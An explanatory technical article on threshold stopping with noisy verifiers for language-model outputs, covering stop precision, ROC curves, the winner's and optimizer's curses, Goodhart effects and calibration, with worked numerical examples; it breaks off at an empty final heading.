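# Winner's curse in threshold stopping with noisy verifiers

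## What is threshold stopping, and where does the winner's curse enter?

Threshold stopping is a method for getting a better answer from a language model by sampling it repeatedly until an output passes a check, then using that output. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt yields different outputs on different runs, and on a hard problem a few of them may be correct while most are not. The model that produces the outputs is the *generator*, and the check is the *verifier*. The verifier can be a trained model that scores each output, a general-purpose model prompted to act as a judge, or a set of unit tests, which run a piece of code on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Most verifiers make mistakes, which is a problem for threshold stopping because an output that the verifier overrates tends to end the search, while one that it underrates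 is discarded. Economists call a closely related effect in auctions the winner's curse.

The procedure takes a problem, a generator, a verifier, a threshold τ and a limit N on the number of attempts.

1. Draw one candidate output from the generator.
2. Compute the verifier's score for it.
3. If the score is at least τ, return the candidate and stop.
4. Otherwise discard it, and go back to step 1 if fewer than N candidates have come up so far.
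5. After N rejections, return nothing.

With unit tests, the score is pass or fail, and the threshold is a pass on every test. In the plain version, the draws are independent, meaning the generator sees neither its earlier attempts nor their scores. Step 5 varies in practice. Some implementations return the best candidate so far, which removes the threshold's protection. In the experiments on mathematics problems for *ROC-n-reroll*, a theoretical study of the method, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) stopped after 25 draws and returned an empty output, which they marked as wrong. They call the method rejection sampling, and other researchers call it resampling.

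Threshold stopping fixes a minimum score and draws candidates until one reaches it, so the number of draws varies. The better-known alternative, best-of-n, draws a fixed number n of candidates and returns the one with the highest score, however low. Dorner and colleagues proved that threshold stopping is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of draws, provided the verifier's two kinds of error trade off in a certain way as the threshold moves.

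### Why stop at the first pass?

Threshold stopping is attractive because repeated sampling often produces a correct output. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that with enough samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, at least one is correct on 98% of a set of competition mathematics problems. Taking the most common answer among the samples gets only about 43% of the problems right. More sampling does little to raise that figure, because on many problems the model's most likely answer is wrong. A verifier that recognises correct outputs could in principle close most of the gap.

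Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, attribute the enthusiasm for resampling to the idea that one can keep generating outputs until one is correct. This works with some verifiers, such as proof checkers, which test each step of a formal proof and accept no invalid proofs. If a proof checker sometimes rejects a valid proof, the generator only needs to draw a few more samples. Unit tests and model judges, however, accept some incorrect outputs, and extra computation cannot distinguish these from the correct outputs that also passed.

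Threshold stopping also has practical drawbacks. Users control how much compute it uses only indirectly, through the threshold, and it is hard to run in parallel because it draws candidates one after another. Dorner and colleagues suggest that this is why the method has received little attention as a way of answering questions, though developers routinely use it to build training data.

An experiment from October 2026 shows what the method can do when the verifier is good. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, Korman (2026) built the generator by training Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, with reinforcement learning until it stopped improving. For the verifier, Korman fine-tuned a copy of the generator to work backwards, reproducing the reasoning from a problem and an answer. An output's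 score is the average log-probability per token that this inverse model assigns to the generator's reasoning, given the problem and the generator's answer. Part of the training raised this score for reasoning that ended in correct answers and lowered it for the rest. Scoring takes one pass through the inverse model and needs no answer key.

Korman compared stopping at the first score above a threshold with stopping on agreement, where sampling ends once the most common answer leads every other by a set number of votes. Korman tested a range of thresholds and leads on the same random orderings of the samples, then compared the rules at settings with the same expected number of draws. The tasks were Countdown (combine four given numbers into an arithmetic expression that hits a target) and GSM8K (school-level word problems). The figures are the percentage of problems on which the rule ended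 with a correct answer.

| Expected draws per problem | Countdown, score threshold | Countdown, vote lead | GSM8K, score threshold | GSM8K, vote lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 2 | 76.7 | 60.6 | 74.7 | 69.4 |
| about 4 | 96.2 | 66.7 | 75.2 | 74.6 |
| about 8 | 96.8 | 74.0 | 76.2 | 75.6 |
| about 32 (all samples) | 96.9 | 75.3 | 76.5 | 75.4 |

On Countdown, two draws with the threshold beat any number of draws with the vote, and four draws come within a point of what the verifier achieves by picking the best of all 32. Because reasoning on this task tends to run longer when it goes wrong, Korman also tried returning the first output whose reasoning was short enough. This did better than the vote but trailed the verifier by 6 to 13 points at every budget. The threshold is faster because a single high enough score can end the search on the first draw, while the vote needs a lead of five,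 which takes at least five draws and may never appear if the answers scatter.

The results on GSM8K are less favorable to the threshold, which leads clearly at two draws but barely after that. Korman puts the final gap, on 472 problems, within noise. More strikingly, going from two draws to 32 adds less than two points to the threshold's accuracy, and close to a quarter of the returned answers are still wrong. On the 141 problems where most of the samples were incorrect, even the highest-scoring of the 32 was wrong 62% of the time.

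These percentages cover only the problems whose 32 samples included both a correct and an incorrect answer (3,483 for Countdown). Korman excluded the rest because every rule scores the same on them. This is fair for comparing rules, but it removes every problem on which all the samples were wrong, where a stopping rule can only be right by returning no answer. The generator is also very small by current standards, and the verifier is a closely related model trained on that generator's own mistakes, which makes it a better match than most users have.

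### The winner's curse

The term "winner's curse" comes from the oil industry. AAPG Explorer, a petroleum geologists' magazine, traces its first appearance to a 1971 article by Capen, Clapp and Campbell, "Competitive Bidding in High Risk Situations". The three worked for the oil company Atlantic Richfield and wanted to know why leases in the Gulf of Mexico had earned the industry so much less than expected.

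Companies bought these leases in sealed-bid sales. Nobody knew how much oil lay under a tract, so each company bid on its own estimate without seeing the others' figures. Suppose a tract is worth $10 million, and five companies estimate its value at 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 million. The average estimate is exactly right, but if each company bids in proportion to its estimate, the one that estimated 14 million wins. Over many tracts, each company ends up with the ones it overvalued and loses the ones it undervalued. Its geologists' estimates can be unbiased across all the tracts they assess and still be too high, on average, for the tracts the company owns. *On Competitive Bidding* (*Operations Research*, 1975) built a formal model of the claim and found that it holds well beyond oil leases. Thaler (1988) recommends demonstrating the effect by auctioning a jar of coins to students. The average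 bid will very probably be less than the value of the coins, and the winning bid will exceed it.

In threshold stopping, a generator produces candidates one at a time until one gets a verifier score that clears a bar, and the procedure returns that one. The winner's curse can arise here without rival bidders, because it only requires that someone keep an item *because* its estimate was high. Suppose a verifier's score is the output's true quality plus an error, and the errors average zero over everything the generator writes. An output whose true quality is a little below the bar passes only if it has a large enough positive error. The bar also filters outputs whose true quality is above it, though less strictly, since a large enough negative error makes them fail. The errors therefore average above zero over the accepted outputs, even though they average zero over all outputs.

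Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give an example with a single candidate. They study systems in which a model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of test questions. Suppose a rewrite lowers accuracy by 2 points, and the measurement has an unbiased random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. Most of the time the test shows a loss and the system discards the rewrite. When luck makes the rewrite look like an improvement, the measurement is on average about 3 points too high, so the system records a gain of about 1 point for a change that lowered accuracy by 2. This overestimate arises without any competing rewrites, because the system keeps the rewrite only when its measured gain is above zero.

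### Two things that can go wrong

Two problems with an accepted output are easy to confuse. The output may be incorrect, in which case the procedure should not have stopped, and we call this a *wrong stop*. The score may also overstate the output's quality, whether or not the output is good enough to use. The frequency of wrong stops and the size of the overstatement have separate formulas, and a remedy for one may not reduce the other.

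Wrong stops and overstated scores can each occur without the other. Suppose a verifier's accepted outputs have an average score of 0.95, read as a probability of being correct, and 95% of them are correct. The scores are not overstated, but one stop in twenty is still wrong. Or suppose a judge that marks essays out of ten has to find one worth at least 7, and gives 9 to essays that a careful panel would give 8. It stops only on essays that are good enough, even though its scores are a point too high. For some verifiers, only one of the two problems applies. Korman's score is an average log-probability of some reasoning text. It does not estimate the chance of a correct answer, so it cannot overstate that chance, but it can still produce wrong stops.

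Hu and Tang's experiments show that a more accurate score does not always come with better instructions. When 16 test questions decided which rewrites to keep, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on held-out ones. With 256 questions, the excess fell to between 1 and 5 points. The larger test set also produced better instructions on a question-classification task, but on GSM8K the true gains did not grow with the number of questions.

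Which question matters more depends on what someone does with the output. Someone who installs the returned code cares whether it works and may never look at the score, while someone who publishes the score as a measure of progress cares a good deal about the overstatement.

### Counting wrong stops

Four quantities determine how often a stop is wrong, and they are easiest to explain with counts from an invented example. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 outputs for one problem, and an *oracle* then determines which are correct. An oracle is a check thorough enough to treat as the truth, such as an expert's review or a far larger set of tests.

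| | Correct | Incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the verifier | 270 | 70 | 340 |
| Rejected by the verifier | 30 | 630 | 660 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The *base rate*, written π, is the share of the generator's outputs that are correct, here 300 in 1,000 or 30%. The *true-accept rate* T is the probability that the verifier accepts a correct output, 270 in 300 or 90%. The *false-accept rate* F is the probability that it accepts an incorrect one, 70 in 700 or 10%. *Stop precision* is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, 270 in 340 or about 79%, and the remaining 21% are wrong stops.

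Stop precision is the probability that the output threshold stopping returns is correct, because with independent draws the first output to pass is a random pick from the accepted row. It is also the easiest of the four figures to misjudge. The verifier here accepts nine in ten correct outputs and rejects nine in ten incorrect ones, but its approval is right less than eight times in ten, rather than the nine a reader might expect, because there are more than twice as many incorrect outputs as correct ones.

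All of these numbers depend on more than the verifier. Dorner and colleagues define T and F for a particular generator and problem, and the same tests can have a low false-accept rate on one model's code and a high one on another's. Raising the threshold lowers F and usually lowers T too. The curve that plots T against F over all thresholds is the verifier's *ROC curve*. In their comparison with best-of-n, Dorner and colleagues assume that this curve is concave, which means that as the threshold falls, the verifier accepts fewer additional correct outputs for each additional incorrect one.

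On a single problem, the attempt limit N, unlike the threshold, affects how often the search returns an output but not how often a returned output is correct. Iyengar shows that the probability of ending with a correct output is the stop precision multiplied by the probability that at least one output passes within N draws. In the table, 34% of outputs pass, so a search takes about three draws on average. With a limit of five, an output passes 87% of the time and the search returns a correct one 69% of the time. With a limit of ten, these figures are 98% and 78%. No limit raises the chance of a correct output above 79%, and 21% of returned outputs are wrong whatever the limit.

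## How often is the first accepted answer wrong?

How often a stop is wrong on a given problem depends on the base rate π, the true-accept rate T and the false-accept rate F. Each draw is correct and passes the verifier with probability πT, and it is incorrect and passes with probability (1 − π)F. The sum of the two is the probability that a draw passes at all. Since the search returns the first output to pass, the probability that this output is correct is the first term's share of the sum:

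stop precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

Every draw has the same chance of passing, so the average number of draws, counting the accepted one, is one divided by that chance:

expected draws = 1 / (πT + (1 − π)F)

Suppose one in five of the generator's outputs is correct (π = 0.2), and the verifier accepts 90% of correct outputs and 10% of incorrect ones. Then 18% of draws are correct and pass, and 8% are incorrect and pass. The search takes 1/0.26, or about 3.8, draws on average. Its stop precision is 0.18/0.26, or 69%, so the first accepted answer is wrong 31% of the time.

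The verifier's contribution is easier to see in odds. The odds that an accepted output is correct are the odds for a fresh draw multiplied by T/F. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 4 and T/F is 9, so the odds for an accepted output are 9 to 4, or a 69% probability as before. Reaching 90% precision on the same problem would take a ratio of 36, so a verifier that accepts 90% of correct outputs could accept at most 2.5% of incorrect ones.

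Real judges can fall far short of this. Iyengar tested eight language-model judges on answers that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave to the 500 competition mathematics problems in MATH-500. On average, the judges accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the incorrect ones, a ratio of 1.8. At those rates, on a problem where one answer in five is correct, more than two thirds of first accepted answers would be wrong.

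Accepting incorrect outputs lowers precision more than rejecting correct ones, because a false rejection only adds a few draws, while a false acceptance ends the search. If the verifier in the example never rejected a correct output, precision would rise only from 69% to 71%. Halving its false-accept rate to 5% would raise precision to 82%.

False accepts matter most when correct outputs are rare. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) gives an example in which 1% of proposed security findings are correct, and a checker accepts 90% of the correct ones and 1% of the rest. Only 47.6% of the accepted findings are correct, because there are 99 incorrect proposals for each correct one. At these rates, a search would take about 53 draws on average to reach its first accepted finding.

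Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, ran into the same problem when studying how to divide a shared budget of attempts among many problems. Bae used a related model's past results to direct attempts towards problems that looked solvable. With a verifier that made no mistakes, this raised the share of problems solved on the hardest set from 14% to 27%. The gain persisted when the verifier rejected 20% of correct outputs, but nearly disappeared when it accepted 5% of incorrect ones. This is consistent with the formula, which shows that if 1% of outputs are correct, a 5% false-accept rate makes about five stops in six wrong, even with T at 100%. Bae also found that most of the reward models tested (models trained to score outputs) barely separated correct from incorrect answers on hard problems, so their ratio of T to F was not far above 1.

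Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested whether the precision formula predicts the improvement from actual resampling. They paired each of 12 open models as generator with each as verifier, making 144 pairs, and tested them on nine benchmarks. For each pair, they calculated the improvement that unlimited resampling should bring, which is the verifier's precision minus the generator's accuracy. They then allowed up to ten attempts, keeping the last if the verifier accepted none. The predicted and actual improvements correlated, more strongly at ten attempts than at three, as expected from a formula for unlimited attempts. The prediction is only approximate because the formula is exact for a single problem, and they pooled problems of different difficulty.

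### What an attempt limit changes

The attempt limit does not affect stop precision, because an output that passes on the tenth draw is as likely to be correct as one that passes on the first. The search reaches draw k only if the verifier rejects the first k − 1 outputs, and the probability of those rejections multiplies the chances of a correct and an incorrect acceptance at draw k by the same factor.

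The table shows how searches end in the example with π = 0.2, T = 0.9 and F = 0.1.

| Attempt limit | Returns nothing | Returns a correct output | Returns an incorrect output | Stop precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 18% | 8% | 69% |
| 3 | 41% | 41% | 18% | 69% |
| 5 | 22% | 54% | 24% | 69% |
| 10 | 5% | 66% | 29% | 69% |
| none | 0% | 69% | 31% | 69% |

With a higher limit, more searches return an answer, but 31% of those extra answers are wrong. Someone who would rather get no answer than a wrong one may therefore prefer a low limit. Returning the last rejected output when the search reaches its limit hardly helps, because fewer than 3% of rejected outputs in this example are correct.

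Drawing more outputs after one passes doesn't help if the procedure then picks at random among the accepted ones. Iyengar simulated this on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, using each problem's public tests as the verifier. Stopping at the first output that passed succeeded about as often as using the full budget on every problem, and used 5% to 25% less of the budget.

Precision is constant from draw to draw when the problem and F are fixed. Across problems of varying difficulty, however, late acceptances come disproportionately from the hard ones, and F can rise during a search if the generator adapts to the verifier.

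### Raising the threshold

Since more attempts cannot improve precision, the obvious remedy is a stricter threshold. This usually lowers both T and F, and precision improves only if the ratio T/F rises. On an ROC curve, with F on the horizontal axis and T on the vertical, a threshold that accepts everything is at the top right corner, where both rates are 1. Raising the threshold moves the point down and to the left, towards the origin. T/F is the slope of the straight line from the origin to that point. If the curve is concave, this slope increases or stays the same as the threshold rises.

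Here is an invented verifier with a concave curve, again with π = 0.2.

| Threshold | T | F | T/F | Stop precision | Expected draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| accepts everything | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1 | 20% | 1.0 |
| lenient | 0.90 | 0.100 | 9 | 69% | 3.8 |
| moderate | 0.70 | 0.050 | 14 | 78% | 5.6 |
| strict | 0.40 | 0.020 | 20 | 83% | 10.4 |
| very strict | 0.10 | 0.005 | 20 | 83% | 41.7 |

The last step quadruples the cost and gains nothing. Near the origin this curve is a straight line with a slope of 20, so T and F shrink in proportion and their ratio stays put. Dorner and colleagues proved the general result. If the curve starts at the origin and is smooth there, with slope T′(0), then as the threshold rises and the expected number of draws grows without limit, stop precision approaches

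T′(0)π / (T′(0)π + 1 − π)

With a slope of 20 and a base rate of 20%, the limit is 4/4.8, or 83%. If the base rate is 1% instead, the limit is only 17%.

The slope of the ROC curve at the origin measures how many times more likely a correct output is than an incorrect one to score at the very top of the range. A verifier can have a large area under the ROC curve, a common summary of its quality, but only a modest slope at the origin, because most of the area comes from thresholds that a strict search never uses.

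Precision can reach 100% if the curve meets the vertical axis above zero, so that T(0) is positive. Some threshold then accepts a share of the correct outputs and no incorrect ones, and the search takes 1/(πT(0)) draws on average. For example, if 30% of correct outputs score higher than any incorrect output and π is 0.2, the search takes about 17 draws and always accepts a correct answer. A sound proof checker works this way. Precision also approaches 100% if the curve becomes vertical at the origin, as it does when the scores of correct and incorrect outputs follow bell curves of equal width with the correct ones centred higher. In that case, however, the number of draws needed grows without limit as precision approaches 100%.

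Best-of-n converges to the same limit as n grows, so the advantage that Dorner and colleagues proved for threshold stopping at equal average compute fades with enough draws. They also considered training the generator by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for passing the threshold and a penalty for drifting from the original model. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the best possible trained model produces the same distribution of outputs as threshold stopping. Such a model would avoid the repeated draws at run time, but the share of wrong outputs would be the same.

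How often a verifier's top-scoring answers are correct varies widely by task. Iyengar used Weaver, a score that combines many weak verifiers, to select the highest-scoring of 4 to 64 answers. The selected answers were correct 86% to 93% of the time on MATH-500, but only about 43% of the time on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On GPQA, selecting by a single judge's pass-or-fail verdict instead gave 46% to 49%.

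### When a stricter threshold makes things worse

All of this assumed a concave curve. Consider a verifier with only three scores, high, medium and low, which the two kinds of output receive at these rates:

| Score | Correct outputs | Incorrect outputs |
|---|---|---|
| high | 10% | 5% |
| medium | 80% | 5% |
| low | 10% | 90% |

Accepting medium or better gives T = 0.9 and F = 0.1, as in the original example, with 69% precision after an average of 3.8 draws. Accepting only high scores gives T = 0.1 and F = 0.05, which lowers precision to 33% and raises the average to 17 draws. A judge could behave like this if it gave its highest scores to long, confident, tidy answers, and a small group of wrong answers had those qualities more often than right answers did. The judge would still be good at spotting ordinary mistakes, so a lenient threshold would work well.

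Dorner and colleagues give the exact condition. Let T′(F) be the slope of the ROC curve at the current threshold. For each additional expected draw that a stricter threshold costs, precision changes at the rate

π(1 − π)(T − F·T′(F)) / (1 − π + π·T′(F))

A stricter threshold increases precision if T/F is greater than the local slope T′(F), and reduces it if T/F is smaller. In the three-score example, T/F is 9 at the medium threshold, but the slope between the medium and strict thresholds is 16. Moving to the strict threshold therefore rejects 16 more percentage points of correct outputs for each additional point of incorrect ones, so precision falls. On a concave curve, the slope never exceeds T/F, so a stricter threshold never reduces precision.

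A strict threshold can also fail when the attempt limit is low, even if the curve is concave. With a single attempt, the chance of returning a correct output is πT, which is never more than the generator's π without a verifier. Iyengar saw this with a coding agent on SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real software issues. With one attempt per issue, discarding patches that a model-based verifier scored below 0.5 cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%. Iyengar's planning method, which picks a threshold from a small labelled sample, used no verifier with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two and a stricter one with four or more.

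### Tests on real questions

Dorner and colleagues (ICLR 2026) first tested the theory on individual questions from GSM8K. They chose from among the first test-set questions that a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, got wrong. For each, they sampled 1,000 responses from a generator. Other models in the Qwen3 and Llama families served as verifiers, reasoning about each response and then scoring it from 0 to 10. In some runs, the score was the average of five such evaluations.

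They estimated each verifier's ROC curve from these scored responses and used it to calculate how accurate threshold stopping should be. They then simulated the search by resampling from the 1,000 responses. The calculated and simulated accuracies agreed closely. For one question with Llama-3.2-3B as the generator, the errors stayed below one percentage point even though one verifier's curve was not quite concave. This agreement confirms the algebra, but it is weaker evidence that the method can forecast accuracy, because the curves and the simulated searches came from the same responses.

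A prompted model gives only a few distinct scores, so the threshold can't be raised past the top one. Even with the threshold at the top score, searches in these experiments often ended after a few draws. To plot longer searches, Dorner and colleagues randomly rejected some of the top-scoring outputs, which made searches longer but left accuracy unchanged. In practice, then, if a judge scores out of ten, the highest accuracy that raising the threshold can achieve is the share of the judge's tens that are correct.

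On one question, number 58, several verifiers looked identical at first. As the threshold rose and the average number of draws increased, accuracy with each of them climbed along the same straight line, and only later did they separate. The two formulas at the start of this section explain why. Combining them gives

stop precision = π × T × expected draws

While a verifier still accepts nearly every correct output, T is close to 1 and precision is about π times the number of draws. Any two such verifiers therefore have about the same precision for the same number of draws. They differ only once the threshold is strict enough to reject correct outputs, and how many they reject has little to do with how they behaved at looser thresholds.

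The pattern also appeared across whole datasets. Dorner and colleagues ran the full GSM8K and MATH-500 test sets with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator and two verifiers, Qwen3-4B and the much larger Qwen3-32B. On GSM8K, the two verifiers gave the same accuracy when searches were short, but their accuracies differed noticeably when the average number of draws was higher. These accuracies are somewhat lower than stop precision because a search that accepted nothing in 25 draws counted as wrong.

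### Why early results cannot predict later ones

Dorner and colleagues proved that this obstacle is general. Suppose someone knows exactly how accurate threshold stopping is at every setting up to some average number of draws, but nothing about stricter settings. If the ROC curve can have any shape, precision could eventually fall to zero or rise to 100%. If the curve must be concave and precision is still rising at the last observed point, precision could stop improving there or rise to 100%.

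The proof works by drawing the missing part of the curve in different ways. Take the invented verifier from the threshold table, and suppose a developer has tried only the settings between "accepts everything" and "lenient", over which the curve happens to be straight. The developer has seen precision climb from 20% to 69% as the average search lengthened from one draw to 3.8. Three concave curves that fit these observations perfectly are:

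- a straight line from the last point to the origin, which holds T/F at 9 and precision at 69% however strict the threshold gets;
- the curve in the table, which levels off at 83%;
- a continuation in the direction the curve was already taking, which meets the vertical axis at T = 0.89 and gives 100% precision after 5.6 draws.

Without concavity, the verifier might also have no correct outputs left above the lenient threshold, and then every further stop would be wrong.

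The theorem rules out extrapolating from accuracy alone, but a developer with an oracle can measure T and F and, for a fixed threshold, use them to predict longer searches fairly well. Iyengar compared two forecasts for limits of up to 8,192 draws, both based on 32 labelled samples per problem. One fitted a power law to the success rate in the sample and extrapolated it. The other estimated the base rates and the verifier's error rates, then applied the precision formula. With a simulated verifier, the power-law forecast kept rising after the real curve had flattened, and its average error was 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for the formula. With real unit tests on CodeContests, the errors were much closer, at 2.8 points for the power law and 2.1 for the formula, averaged over labelled samples of 8 to 64 per problem.

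Predicting the effect of a stricter threshold takes more labels because it depends on the rare outputs with the highest scores. At the "very strict" setting in the table, only 24 of 1,000 outputs would pass, and about 4 of those would be wrong. A precision estimate from 24 outputs has a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way, too wide to distinguish a verifier with a 75% ceiling from one with a 90% ceiling. A developer who wants a narrower margin has to generate many more outputs, but the oracle only needs to check those that pass.

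## How far does the passing score overstate quality?

A score that clears the threshold tends to be too high, and we can use a simple model to estimate by how much. Suppose each output has a true quality Q on a continuous scale, rather than being correct or incorrect. The verifier's score is S = Q + E, where the error E is independent of Q. Both Q and E follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the errors vary as much as true quality does but average zero at every level of quality. The search stops at the first score of 2 or more.

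1. The variances of independent quantities add up, so S is normal with a mean of 0 and a variance of 2. Its standard deviation is √2, or 1.414.
2. The threshold is 2/1.414 = 1.414 standard deviations above the mean. A normal variable is at least that high 7.9% of the time, so the search takes about 12.7 draws on average.
3. When a normal variable exceeds a point z standard deviations above its mean, it is on average φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)) standard deviations above the mean. Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and 1 − Φ(z) is the area to its right. For z = 1.414 this gives 0.1468/0.0786 = 1.866, so the average passing score is 1.866 × 1.414 = 2.64.
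4. Q and E have the same distribution, so each accounts for half of any given score on average. Accepted outputs therefore have an average quality of 1.32 and an average error of 1.32.

More generally, quality accounts for the same share of a score as of the variance, Var(Q)/(Var(Q) + Var(E)). Halving the standard deviation of the errors raises that share from 50% to 80% and cuts the overstatement from 1.32 to 0.49.

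If a user sets the threshold at 2 because they need a quality of at least 2, 82% of accepted outputs fall short. A passing score is also a poor guide to which outputs fall short, since the correlation between score and quality is only 0.37 among accepted outputs, compared with 0.71 among all outputs.

Like stop precision, the overstatement does not depend on how many attempts the search took. When draws are independent, earlier rejections don't affect the output that passes, so its score overstates its quality by 1.32 on average whether it came first or fiftieth. The overstatement grows only if someone raises the threshold. In this model, the overstatement from best-of-n grows with n, from an average of 1.09 for the highest of 10 scores to 1.77 for the highest of 100.

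Hu and Tang tested a version of this model on their instruction-rewriting systems, which in each round kept the best-scoring of four rewrites if it beat the current instructions. For rewrites kept in the first round, the normal model predicted that the measured gain would be 9.0 percentage points too high with 16 test questions, and the observed excess was 9.1 points. With 64 questions, the predicted excess was 3.8 points and the observed excess was 3.2. The predictions were much less accurate for individual tasks. On one task with 16 questions, the predicted excess was 7.0 points and the observed excess was 12.9.

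### Rare large errors

With normal errors, a higher threshold always brings better outputs, although the overstatement also grows. A higher threshold can fail to improve outputs if the verifier occasionally makes a very large error. The table gives the average score and average true quality of accepted outputs in the same model with an added glitch, which raises the score of one output in a thousand by 10 points, whatever its quality.

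| Threshold | Score, normal errors | Quality, normal errors | Score, with glitch | Quality, with glitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 2.73 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 3.51 | 1.75 | 3.87 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 4.42 | 2.21 | 6.09 | 1.55 |
| 5 | 5.35 | 2.68 | 9.21 | 0.45 |

At a threshold of 2, the glitch has little effect because about 79 outputs in a thousand pass without it. At a threshold of 5, only 0.2 in a thousand pass without it, so 83% of accepted outputs passed because of the glitch and are of average quality.

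*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves how the average quality of accepted outputs changes as the threshold rises without limit, when errors are independent of quality. If very large errors become rare fast enough, as they do under a normal distribution, average quality also rises without limit, provided quality has no upper bound. If errors are heavy-tailed, for instance following a power law, and extreme quality is sufficiently rarer than extreme error, average quality falls back to that of an unselected output. Errors with exponential tails give an intermediate result. For example, if quality is normal and errors are double-exponential, both with variance 1, average quality levels off at 1.41 above that of an unselected output.

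Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. For one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, the scores of 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. A search for text with an extreme score found nothing above 2.24, compared with an average of about 0.33. These results are reassuring about the two models, but an error that occurs once in 100,000 outputs could easily be absent from a sample of 16,000.

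Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the weaker assumption is that error is independent of quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped it in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. When quality and error are jointly normal and quality varies more than error, the average quality of accepted outputs still rises with the threshold, though correlation changes how fast. They also constructed a heavy-tailed case in which the worst outputs tend to get the largest errors. In that case, the average quality of accepted outputs falls towards the lowest possible value as the threshold rises, so a search with a high threshold does worse than picking an output at random.

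### The calibration objection

A statistician could object that the normal model builds the curse in by assuming a badly scaled score. Suppose instead that the score is a probability of being correct, and that it is *calibrated*: of the outputs that score 0.8, 80% are correct, and likewise for every other score. Let Y be 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one, so that calibration means E[Y | S] = S. Then

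E[Y | S ≥ τ] = E[ E[Y | S] | S ≥ τ ], because the score alone determines whether an output passes,

E[ E[Y | S] | S ≥ τ ] = E[ S | S ≥ τ ], because the score is calibrated.

The share of accepted outputs that are correct equals their average score, so the passing score doesn't overstate quality. At most 1 − τ of stops are wrong, since every passing score is at least τ.

The proof is correct for any threshold. It does not contradict the normal model because the two make different assumptions about the errors. The normal model assumes that errors average zero among outputs of the same quality Q, while calibration means that they average zero among outputs with the same score S. A verifier that makes any errors cannot satisfy both. If it did, the average of S × Q would equal both the average of Q² and the average of S², so the average of (S − Q)² would be zero.

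Dividing the normal model's score by two calibrates it. The threshold of 2 becomes 1, and accepted outputs average 1.32 in both score and quality. Rescaling removes the overstatement but doesn't prevent any wrong stops, because the search still accepts exactly the same outputs.

The two assumptions are easy to mix up. In a comment on Gelman's blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a reader describes being confused for a long while because the curse seemed to violate the rule of averages used in the first line of the proof. The reader resolved the confusion by recognizing that decision-makers do not know the true expected payoffs and have to estimate them from samples.

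### Do Bayesian estimates need a correction for selection?

Statisticians have debated a more general version of this objection. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies people who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option's estimate is too high on average. With three equally good options and independent normal errors, the average excess is 0.85 standard deviations of the error, and with ten options it is 1.54.

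Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the chosen option's overestimate is at least zero on average. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero.

The highest estimate tends to overstate an option's value even when it usually identifies the best option. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in the simulation behind their earlier report that the disappointment (the estimate minus the true value) shrinks quickly when the options differ in value. If the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the highest estimate identifies the best option 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 first reported.

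Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. The decision-maker starts with a prior, a distribution of how good such options usually are, and combines it with each estimate to get a posterior mean, which is usually less extreme than the estimate. If the prior is right, choosing the option with the highest posterior mean brings no disappointment on average. Dividing the score by two in the normal model is the same adjustment.

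Statisticians disagree about whether the posterior mean needs a further correction when it was selected for being high. Frequentists usually hold that the analysis must account for selection, because a procedure that always reports the largest of many estimates will repeatedly overstate the true value. Dawid argued in 1994 that a Bayesian needs no such correction, because the posterior already takes all the data into account and so is the same whether the analyst chose the option before or after seeing the results. He also warned that this conclusion depends heavily on the prior.

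*A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's* (Senn, 2008) illustrates both halves of that position with simulated drug compounds. In each of 1,000 runs, Senn drew ten true effects from a standard normal distribution and added measurement errors with a variance of 4. In half of the runs he picked a compound at random, and in the other half he picked the one with the highest measurement. In theory, the expected true effect is one fifth of the measurement. The fitted ratios were 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the highest ones, so the selected compounds needed no extra correction.

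Senn then supposed that the compounds belong to a chemical class whose average effect is itself unknown. The best estimate for the top compound then depends on the other measurements too, because they give information about the class. In one example, the top compound measures 3 and the others average 1. If the compounds are independent, the best estimate for the top one is 2, however many others there are. If members of the class are all alike, it falls to about 1.3 with five compounds. If most of the variation is within the class, it can be higher than 2. The same data can therefore give quite different estimates, depending on the prior.

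Dawid's argument is convincing given its assumptions, but it protects a verifier's score only to the extent that the score is calibrated for the outputs being judged. The frequentist concern still applies when the prior is wrong, and for a verifier the relevant prior includes how often this generator solves this problem. Rejected attempts are evidence about that rate, so a score that ignores them can lose its calibration over a long search.

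### Why good average calibration is not enough

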